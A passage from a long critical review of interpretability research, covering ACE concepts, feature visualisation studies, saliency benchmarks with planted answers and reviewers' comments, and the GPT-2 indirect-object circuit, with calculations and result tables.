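Neither human test involved the network's predictions, so participants would have given the same answers whether or not the network used a concept. For example, asphalt appears in almost every photo of a police van, and most people could name it easily. Ghorbani and colleagues expected ACE to group it into a coherent cluster, but they report that it was not salient for "police van".

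People in an intruder test can also reject a concept that the network depends on. Some of ACE's clusters looked incoherent, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that this may be because a network can treat things as similar that people do not. None of the incoherent clusters was among the five highest-scoring concepts for any of the 100 classes tested.

To test salience, the researchers adapted a deletion test from Dabkowski and Gal. They took 1,000 photos and added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. The top five concepts alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photos it had got right. As controls, they also removed concepts in random order and in reverse order. As in other deletion tests, however, the network had to classify photos with pieces missing.

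They also made collages by pasting examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network correctly classified more than 80% of the collages for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for more than half of the classes. The preprint gives chance as 0.001%, but with 1,000 possible classes it is 0.1%, which is still far below these results. The network classified patches of zebra skin as "zebra" even without the animal's outline.

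The collages are good evidence that the network can recognise many classes from these fragments alone. They are weaker evidence for the TCAV scores, because Ghorbani and colleagues report no collages made from low-scoring fragments of the same photos, which the network might have recognised equally well.

The most useful finding about the network came from the concept scores, not from the participants. The top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and the researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photos they checked. People judging explanations by plausibility might well have preferred the ball.

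### What the ACE reviewers said

NeurIPS published three reviews of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper. Reviewer 1 found the results convincing but thought the user study "could use a bit more quantification". The reviewer was unsure what the 77% meant across the whole experiment and suggested scoring how similar the participants' descriptions were. Such a score would have helped with answers like "person" and "face", but it would only have measured how much people agree with one another. Reviewer 1 also asked why the paper used TCAV instead of other measures of importance, which is closer to the question of what the network uses.

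Reviewer 2 wrote that the evaluation was thorough and used "appropriate methodologies". The reviewer treated the intruder test as a measure of coherence, and adding and removing concepts as a measure of salience. Reviewer 2 recognised more clearly than the other two reviewers that the experiments measured different things, but did not discuss how well any of them worked.

Reviewer 3 called the criteria for a good concept "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous". Cars, for example, are a meaningful concept, but they can look so different from one another that they fail the test of coherence. The reviewer also could not tell whether "zebra pattern" would count as a high-level concept or just a texture. This affects the human studies too, since how much a coherence score of 99% tells readers depends on how well coherence is defined.

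The same reviewer really liked that the paper included experiments with people, but found the description of them "very hard to follow" and wanted it heavily revised. Reviewer 3 also objected to the claim that ACE removes the need for people to look for concepts. If the algorithm extracts rubbish, the reviewer argued, nobody can use its output to debug a model.

Reviewer 3 was sure that the figure showing the collages would "garner a lot of attention" and wanted it to be more prominent. This enthusiasm for a striking picture is less worrying than it would be if the picture were the only evidence, because the collages were also a direct test of the network. They are more relevant to its behaviour than either human study.

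The meta-review of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper says the reviewers found the work thoroughly evaluated, and calls the criteria "somewhat vague". It treats the objections as matters of presentation and doesn't mention the complaints about the human studies. None of the reviewers asked whether people would find clusters from an unrelated network just as coherent. If people would, the intruder test would provide no evidence specific to the network that ACE was supposed to explain.

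### Feature visualisation and Distill

Researchers use feature visualisation to study individual units. A unit here is usually one of the detectors in a layer, which the network applies at every position in an image. To visualise a unit, researchers start with random noise, then repeatedly calculate how each pixel affects the unit's activation and adjust the pixels to raise it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generally used 2,560 of these steps per image to visualise the units of GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017).

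The simplest version of this procedure produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real photos. Researchers therefore constrain the search, for example by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. They can also use a second model, trained on photos, to keep the image realistic. However, a more realistic image isn't necessarily a more accurate picture of what activates the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that when a second model is used, it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from that model.

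*Feature Visualization* argues for generating synthetic images because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Searching a dataset for the photos that activate a unit most would be easier, but photos may not reveal whether a unit detects dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, since the two usually appear together. A synthetic image might show only an eye. The paper supports its claim about optimisation with examples but no measurements.

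One of its examples shows how a single image can mislead. The image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, suggesting that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and the unit seemed to detect mainly fur. The photos that activated it included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The researchers put images of every channel of the network in an appendix, so readers can check whether the examples are typical. They concluded that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

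The article lists three anonymous reviews, and the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow stepped in to handle the review process. Justin Gilmer was the acting editor for a sequel by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Distill named two of the sequel's three reviewers, Qiqi Yan and Guillaume Alain. Goodfellow and Gilmer also co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so both articles had editors with a close interest in whether explanations are reliable. This section uses the articles in place of the reviews, and the articles do not show what the reviewers asked for.

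The sequel combines feature visualisations with other methods in interactive displays. A display might represent a unit by a picture of a floppy ear and show how much the unit contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". The researchers call these displays speculative and discuss whether to trust them. They had checked what units meant by generating varied images and looking at photos that activated each unit to different degrees. These checks are sensible, but the researchers judged the pictures themselves and did not report how often an interpretation failed.

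### Predicting which photo activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the Distill method with human participants in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. ICLR accepted the paper for 2021, and this section uses the published version in place of the review thread.

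In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. The references were either synthetic images or natural photos from ImageNet. The participant also saw two new photos, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the unit. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

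This is forward simulation applied to a unit inside a network. Researchers can compute the unit's activation for any photo, so every question has a correct answer even though nobody knows the correct description of the unit. ACE's participants, by contrast, could only agree or disagree with the researchers' grouping of images.

In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with natural photos, and close to chance without any reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photos. Borowski and colleagues had included the photos as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images. Without that baseline, 82% would have looked like a clear success for feature visualisation.

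In a second experiment with the same arrangement, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photos. With a single reference image, as in many publications, the scores were about 64% and 73%. People who knew about CNNs did no better than people who did not. Participants did slightly better on units that researchers had picked as interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. This counts against the suspicion that published visualisations mislead because researchers choose the best units, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

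The photos had one advantage, which is that participants could choose correctly without identifying the feature a unit detects. If a unit detects fur and most of the photos that activate it show dogs, a participant who sees dogs in the references and a dog in one of the new photos will choose correctly without realising that fur matters. Borowski and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that such explanations are mainly meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photos, but it does not settle whether synthetic images are better at separating causes from correlates, as *Feature Visualization* claimed.

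The researchers also made the task as easy as they could. They chose new photos that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, to estimate the most that the images could help. The result is therefore little evidence of how much the images help with photos that activate a unit moderately.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed the question of causes in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They credit the idea to "several reviewer and audience comments" on the earlier paper. This is unusually direct evidence that reviewing helped prompt an experiment, though they do not separate the reviewers' comments from the audience's. Because the experiment appeared in a new paper, comparing the submitted and final versions of the first one would not reveal it. NeurIPS published reviews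 of the follow-up, but this account relies on the paper.

The researchers took a photo that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. They placed one square where it left the unit's activation lowest and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit detects a dog's eye, the right choice is the copy with the eye visible. Noticing that the reference images show dogs doesn't help, because both copies show the same dog.

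The researchers recruited participants online and kept only those who passed several attention and effort checks, which left 50 for each type of reference. Two of the researchers also did the task themselves.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Natural photos | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic images and photos together | 67% | 68% |
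| Photos blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Zimmermann and colleagues found that online participants did significantly better with any type of reference than with none, but found no significant difference between the types. The gain over no references was small. People could reach 60% without knowing anything about the unit, probably because units often respond to conspicuous things. Always choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object would have given 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. Participants shown synthetic images scored only four percentage points higher than these rules.

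The ten-point lead of natural photos over synthetic images had also disappeared. The researchers repeated part of the earlier experiment online and again found that photos were better, so the change of participants cannot explain the disappearance. The lead probably disappeared because people in the earlier task had partly been matching kinds of object or scene.

These results count strongly against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at revealing causes, at least for this method and network. They do not rule out that the images contain some such information. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what a unit detects. Scores also varied widely between units. Participants did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but scored near chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the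 activation.

Other researchers could reuse the task because its answers come from the network. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) closely followed it to evaluate MACO, a newer visualisation method, on three networks.

### Visualisations that mislead

Human studies with untampered networks cannot test whether someone could deliberately make a visualisation misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a person who controls the network can make its units appear to detect almost anything. The paper appeared at ICML in 2024, before that conference published reviews.

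Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. The researchers add a detector *E* that outputs 1 for a natural photo and 0 for a synthetic image. This is easy to train because synthetic images look unlike photos at every stage of their creation. They then build a new unit *A*:

$$A=\text{ReLU}(D-kE)+\text{ReLU}(F-k(1-E))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *k* is a very large number. For a photo, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The unit responds to feathers in real photos, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

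Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet in this way, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make units produce an image of the Mona Lisa. They also used a different method, which needs no detector, to make all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

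These experiments are a good reason for an auditor not to rely on feature visualisations of a company's model. They do not show that the images are misleading when nobody has tampered with the network. For that, the researchers designed a sanity check using GoogLeNet's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They visualised the "cat" unit, for example, and compared the activity that this image and real photos caused in every layer. If *s* is the rank correlation between two patterns of activity, the score for a layer is

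$$\frac{s(\text{synthetic cat},\text{cat photo})-s(\text{cat photo},\text{other photo})}{s(\text{cat photo},\text{cat photo})-s(\text{cat photo},\text{other photo})}$$

A score of 1 means that the network processes the synthetic cat as similarly to cat photos as it would another cat photo. A score of 0 means that the processing is no more similar than it would be for a photo of an aeroplane. Averaged over classes, the scores stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

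Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images is stronger than the evidence supports. A line drawing of a cat has different textures from a photo but can still correctly show that ears and whiskers matter. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that processing should at least be similar in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. However, participants in Borowski and colleagues' study used synthetic images to predict units' responses to natural photos and were right far more often than chance, so the synthetic images must carry some information about those responses.

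The researchers also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's most and least activating inputs. Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1, and both peak at the same synthetic image of feathers. One also gives 0.9 for every photo of a dog, while the other gives 0. Their visualisations could still be identical. Someone who always guesses that a unit's activation is 0.5 will never be wrong by more than 0.5, and the theorem shows that no way of interpreting the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The theorem concerns the worst case. Trained networks may rarely contain units that differ this much, but researchers would have to study the networks, not just the visualisations, to establish that.

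Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also recommend looking at natural photos alongside the synthetic images, as the Distill researchers had done. However, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* describes an attack that manipulates both kinds of image at once, so an auditor cannot be sure that either is right even when they agree.

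## Benchmarks with a planted answer, reviewed in 2020

Researchers can plant the right answer in the training data and score a saliency map against it, instead of asking people to judge the map. One way is to generate data that is pure noise except for a few values that depend on the label. Another is to add a shortcut to ordinary photos, such as a background that always goes with one label, and confirm that the network learned it. Some researchers go further and build a network around a known circuit, a subset of components that carries out the task.

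In 2020, NeurIPS accepted three papers that compared saliency maps with a supposedly correct answer, and it published four reviews, a meta-review and the authors' reply for each. The weak point in these comparisons is inferring what the network uses from what is in the data. The researchers know which features are informative, meaning that they could help to predict the label, but a faithful map has to show which features the network uses, and it may not use all the informative ones.

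### A signal hidden in noise

A time series records one or more quantities at successive moments, such as a patient's pulse and temperature every hour. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether saliency methods work on such data. They generated artificial samples, each with 2,500 values of noise (50 features at 50 time steps). In most of the datasets, they then added 1 to every value in a chosen block for samples in one class, and subtracted 1 for samples in the other. In the "Middle Box" layout, the block is in the centre and covers more than 35% of the values. In other layouts, the block moves from sample to sample or covers less than 5% of the values. They combined the layouts with seven ways of generating the noise to make 70 datasets.

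The researchers trained several kinds of network and reported results for those with more than 95% accuracy. They scored maps by precision and recall. If the block holds 900 values and a map marks 500, of which 300 are in the block, precision is 300/500 = 0.6 and recall is 300/900 = 0.33. The benchmark weights each value by its saliency and combines precision and recall into a score called AUPR, where higher is better.

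They also ran a deletion test. Since they knew how they had generated the noise, they could replace deleted values with fresh noise, which looks more natural than replacing pixels in a photo with grey. But a block with holes in it is still unlike anything in the training data.

The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right features, and tended to highlight almost every feature at a step that mattered. For LSTMs, a common type of network, the deletion test could not clearly separate the methods from random scores. The maps did pick out the block when the researchers treated the same data as a picture and trained an image classifier on it. In most cases, the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy also had the lowest precision and recall, which is a reason to distrust deletion tests for ranking maps.

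Ismail and colleagues' remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, first masks all the features at one time step, recomputes the map, and adds up how much the scores change. If the total is above a threshold, the method masks the features at that step one by one and adds up the changes for each. A feature's final score at that step is the product of the two totals. For a sample with 50 time steps and 50 features, if ten steps pass the threshold, this takes 50 + 10 × 50 = 550 extra maps. For one type of network, the method raised the gradient's AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved.

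### Three values out of 900

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network might not need all the informative features. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. In the simplest version of Middle Box, each value in the block is 1 or −1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A network that adds up *n* of these values and checks the sign of the total has an accuracy of

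$$\Phi(\sqrt{n})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *n* = 3, this is 95.8%. A network could therefore pass the 95% threshold by reading three of about 900 informative values, and a perfectly faithful map of it would have a recall of 0.003. Trained networks probably use many more, but a low recall can't tell researchers whether the map missed the values or the network ignored them.

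Precision can penalize a faithful map, though the risk is less obvious because the values outside the block don't depend on the label. In some of the datasets, the noise at one moment resembles the noise just before it. A network can then use a value next to the block to estimate the noise inside it and subtract that noise, much as the linear model that computes $x_1-x_2$ uses its second input. A faithful map would mark the neighbouring value, which would lower its precision.

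### A "unit test" for saliency methods

In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2020), Reviewer 1 wrote that evaluation against objective ground truth was "always nice to see" and generally more significant than work with only a subjective basis. The reviewer wanted a comparison with simple masking, which scores each value by how much the prediction changes when that value is set to zero. Reviewer 2 doubted that the datasets covered most of the issues in real data. Reviewer 4 thought the remedy required a lot of computation and was not novel.

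Reviewer 3's most serious objection was that six of the submission's seven datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time. The finding that methods confuse time with features might then reflect how the authors had built the data more than it reflects the methods. The reviewer asked why they had not used processes that really unfold in time.

In the reply that NeurIPS published, the authors reported a new dataset with such a process and said the findings were consistent. They also ran the masking comparison for Reviewer 1. These are some of the AUPR scores, with the informative values in a short time window in "Rare Time":

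| Data and network | Gradient | Masking | Gradient with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box, LSTM variant | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.677 |
| Middle Box, convolutional | 0.237 | 0.348 | 0.541 |
| Middle Box, transformer | 0.288 | 0.382 | 0.437 |
| Rare Time, LSTM variant | 0.218 | 0.180 | 0.378 |
| Rare Time, convolutional | 0.334 | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Rare Time, transformer | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.307 |

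The authors concluded that masking "does not perform well", but it beat the plain gradient for two of the three networks on Middle Box. Rescaling also made the gradient much worse in one of the six cases. None of the reviewers mentioned either result in their published comments.

Reviewer 3 acknowledged the authors' care and raised the score from 3 to 4. The published paper goes further than the reply, with seven noise processes and four additional methods that mask, permute or sample features. These changes closely match the requests but only partly meet Reviewer 3's objection. The noise now behaves like a time series, but in most layouts the signal is still a constant added to a block.

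The authors also told Reviewer 2 that saliency scores had a similar distribution on real brain scans and on the artificial data. This is weak evidence that the findings on artificial data apply to real scans. Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real scan, so similar distributions can't show that the methods make the same mistakes on both.

In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair saw merit in the criticism that synthetic results might not carry over to real datasets, but liked the idea of using the benchmarks as "a sort of a 'unit test'". A unit test checks one piece of software on a simple case with a known correct output. Passing doesn't show that the whole program works, but failing usually means that something is wrong. This is a sensible argument for accepting artificial data. The area chair also asked for more work on realistic datasets in the final version.

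This unit test is reliable only if its expected output is correct, however, and that output assumes that the network uses the whole block. Reviewer 3 came closest to raising this problem by asking whether every time point explained the prediction. The authors replied that all time steps contribute to the output, which describes the task they had set but doesn't show which time steps each trained network uses.

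### Planting bugs in a classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked which faults each saliency method helps people find. They planted four faults: a misleading background, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and test images of a kind the network was not trained on.

For the first fault, they placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labeled sky as bird and forest as dog 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut. Running this check is much better than assuming the stated fault is present, but it shows only that the background is enough for the network to choose a label, not that the network ignores the animals. They could have tested that with pictures of dogs against the sky and birds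 in the bamboo.

The researchers nevertheless used SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity index from the randomisation tests, to compare the maps with a mask that assigns all the importance to the background. Most of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with almost zero for random noise. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the most successful methods in the remove-and-retrain test, scored 0.06 and 0.08. Against a second mask, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest at 0.98. But the researchers had weighted this mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal. A high score therefore shows mainly that adding the animal barely changed the map, which could also happen with a bad map.

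The other faults were harder to detect. For the second, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same photo from a network trained with its right label and one trained with its wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. The maps may have failed to reveal the fault, or the network may not have learned many of the wrong labels, since it got only 93.2% of its training photos right. If it didn't learn them, the maps should stay the same.

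The maps barely changed when the upper layers had random weights for several methods, including PatternNet, which a reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had wanted to see tested in 2018. For unfamiliar images, some maps looked similar even though their pixel rankings were unrelated. For example, gradient maps of the same clothing picture from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on digits, had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of about 0.001.

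### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photos of dogs, the network's predictions and the saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for three of the five conditions were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
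|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients gave the sound network and the one with the misleading background the same median rating. Yet its maps had the highest similarity to the first background mask. A map can apparently match a planted answer fairly well without helping people reject a faulty network. For the other faults, participants relied mainly on the wrong predictions and rarely gave the maps as their reason.

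In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, Reviewer 1 noticed a flaw in that last result. Participants could give only one reason, though they could also write their own answer. Someone who used both the prediction and the map had to leave one out, and a wrong label is the more obvious reason to give. The reviewer suggested allowing several reasons or showing only correct predictions. The second would be the better experiment, because a saliency map could add information when a network is right for the wrong reason.

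The same reviewer wanted other types of explanation, such as influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected a prediction. The authors reported a small test of this in their reply, which NeurIPS published. For inputs with the misleading background, 91% of the most influential training examples also had it. Reviewer 1 considered the main concern about generality settled and kept a score of 7.

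Reviewer 2 found little new in the paper, since earlier studies had already shown people relying on predictions and ignoring explanations, and called the user study "not quite thorough". The reviewer also wanted to know what participants understood about machine learning and what the researchers had told them about the training data. These details matter especially for the background condition, because a participant who has never heard of shortcuts may not see a highlighted forest as a fault. Reviewer 3 liked the study but objected to drawing conclusions about explanations in general from image classifiers alone. Reviewer 4 called SSIM ad hoc.

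None of the four reviewers asked whether the network still used the animals. The NeurIPS meta-review praises the "really strong empirical results (and user study)" and asks for more precise characterisation and theory. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) later raised the transfer problem for this kind of work too and proposed a shared collection of decoy datasets and faulty models.

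### When the "ground truth" is an outline

The third paper, *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020), studied what happens to saliency maps when engineers shrink a network to fit on a small device. It used the words "ground truth" differently, for outlines that people had drawn around the objects in photos, and compared GradCAM maps with those outlines. The highest-scoring point fell inside the outline for 80.2% of the photos that the full network classified correctly. For a compressed network about a fiftieth of the size, the figure was 67.3%.

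To prevent this, they trained the small network to copy the large one's maps as well as to predict the labels. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\beta\left\|\frac{M_{\text{small}}}{\|M_{\text{small}}\|}-\frac{M_{\text{large}}}{\|M_{\text{large}}\|}\right\|$$

where each *M* is a network's map and β sets the strength of the penalty. The highest point then fell inside the outline for 79.1% of photos, and the small network's predictions improved too.

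An object's outline, like the boxes that Dabkowski and Gal used, shows where the object is but not what a network used to recognise it. Park and colleagues suggest that a compressed network lacks the capacity for its usual procedure and relies on shortcuts. If they are right, a map whose highlighted area shifts from a bus to the road may accurately show the shortcut, and training the network to highlight the bus instead could hide it.

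In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published, Reviewer 1 pointed out that the authors had measured whether the small network's maps resembled the large network's and whether they matched the outlines, but not whether they were "indicative of the decision-making process of the child model". The reviewer thought it unlikely that the small network was merely imitating the maps and treated this as a minor concern, but suggested altering the least important pixels and measuring how the model's performance changed.

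According to the reply that NeurIPS published, the authors ran a different test, remove-and-retrain. The small network's maps did almost as well as the large one's, and the authors took this to mean that the small network's maps reflected its own decisions. But the small network plays no part in this test after it has produced its maps. If it copied the large network's maps perfectly, both sets of maps would get the same result apart from chance variation in training, however differently the two networks made their decisions. The test therefore can't detect the imitation that Reviewer 1 was worried about. The reviewer nevertheless wrote that the authors had addressed both main concerns, and raised the score.

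Reviewer 2 also raised the score after the authors repeated an experiment five times and reported how much the results varied. Reviewers 3 and 4 still found the method too close to earlier work. The area chair recommended acceptance in the NeurIPS meta-review because the method was simple and effective, but would have preferred maps from masking methods such as Dabkowski and Gal's. The meta-review doesn't mention faithfulness.

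### Checking that the network follows the rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, addressed both problems, the use of outlines and the uncertainty about what a network learned from planted data. ICML accepted the paper in 2022 without publishing reviews. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues described the usual standard as "What Looks Good (as Expected) is Correct". People expect a network that recognises baseball bats to rely on the bat, but it might instead rely on a player and a glove.

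Each small black image in the SMERF benchmark contains an A, a B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both, all in random positions. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers choose a rule, such as "answer 1 only if both boxes are present", label the images accordingly and train a network on them. They then test the network on new images from every combination that the rule covers.

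This last step is a good answer to the objection that a network may not use the planted feature as intended. Under the two-box rule, a network that used only the large box would be wrong on the three combinations with a large box and no small one, and would get 75% right if all 12 combinations were equally common. The trained network was almost perfectly accurate on each combination. In the debugging experiment, sky and bamboo never appeared with the "wrong" animal, so that network could have used either the background or the animal. A similar check for the time series would need samples in which only part of the block contains the signal.

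Kim and colleagues counted a map as a success if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects, and as a failure if more of the score fell on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. They tested ten leading methods on two simple rules, which depend on one object, and five complex rules, which depend on several. On the simple rules, most methods passed the success threshold on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backprop did not. The plain gradient had passed the 2018 randomisation test. For both simple rules, only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

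Every method scored lower on the complex rules. Only one method, a form of LRP, succeeded on all such combinations, and only for the two-box rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted almost every object regardless of the rule, so a user could not tell whether a network relied on the letter or the boxes. The researchers had checked that the networks had learned the rules, so they could not attribute these failures to a network that had learned something else.

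The test images show which objects affect the answer, but researchers still have to decide how a map should divide the credit among them. If the network answers 0 because the small box is missing, that box has no pixels for a map to mark. Kim and colleagues treat such an image as having no relevant object under the two-box rule, but a map that highlights the large box isn't obviously wrong.

Whether the results transfer to real data also remains uncertain. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photos of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores fell, and every method was far below the threshold even on the simple rules. They suggest that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in more complicated settings. The stadium results support this for cluttered backgrounds, but the relevant objects were still letters and boxes.

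## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, reviewed for ICLR 2023

Even a correct saliency map doesn't explain how a network gets from the important parts of an input to its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that explanation by changing the network's internal activity and measuring the effect on its output. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues applied this approach to GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. They described a circuit of 26 heads that the model uses to choose between two names.

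ICLR 2023 accepted the paper. This account uses the November 2022 preprint and later recollections of the reviews instead of the review thread.

### Finding the heads

Most people would complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score called a logit, which is higher for more probable words. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

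Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit solves the task by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To find the circuit's parts, they used a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends directly to a later component with what that head sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been passing on something the model needed. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then worked back towards the input by finding the heads that affect those. They sorted the heads they found into seven classes.

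| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token | Link the second "John" to the first and record where the first one was |
| Induction | Do the same job with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
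| Name mover | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

The researchers also tested their suspicion that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Altering only the position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position lowered it by less than 8% as much. To the researchers' surprise, disabling all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

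### Three criteria for a circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers knocked out heads by replacing their output with its average over sentences containing three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. They report that they first averaged over the task's own sentences, which all contain a repeated name. That average still carried information about the repetition, so knocking out the duplicate-token heads seemed to do little harm.

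Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when the researchers knock out every head outside a circuit *C*, and let *M* be the whole model. The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

to be small. This is narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense, because a circuit can match the model's performance without reflecting everything the model computes. The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage, so that

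$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. The third, minimality, requires every head *v* in the circuit to matter in at least one situation, so that

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large for some set *K*.

Suppose a model has two interchangeable parts, A and B, either of which produces a logit difference of 4, and an idle part, U.

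| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, 4 against 4 | No: without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 4 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once B is gone, removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0 |
| A, B and U | Yes | Yes | No: removing U never changes anything |

A test that deletes one part at a time would fail here, as it does when snow and muzzle are each enough for the label "wolf", because deleting either one leaves the label unchanged. The second and third criteria solve this problem by removing parts in combination.

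### How the circuit did

The circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, with a logit difference 0.46 below the model's. In the completeness tests, the circuit and the model stayed close when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search for the most damaging sets found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They reported this failure and could not explain most of the sets responsible. For minimality, they chose a suitable *K* for each head, and every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total, which is a low threshold.

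"Interpretability in the Wild" also compared its circuit with a naive version that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it did better than the full circuit on the first criterion. Random knockouts showed that the naive circuit was less complete, but the search for damaging sets of heads found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Without this valuable control, the full circuit's 87% would have looked like strong evidence for its particular 26 heads, even though a smaller set could match the model more closely.

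If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The circuit had therefore helped to predict a weakness, although they concede that someone could have found it without the circuit. The result also counts against their three-step procedure, which would eliminate both names and leave no answer, whereas GPT-2 still rated the right name more likely about 77% of the time.

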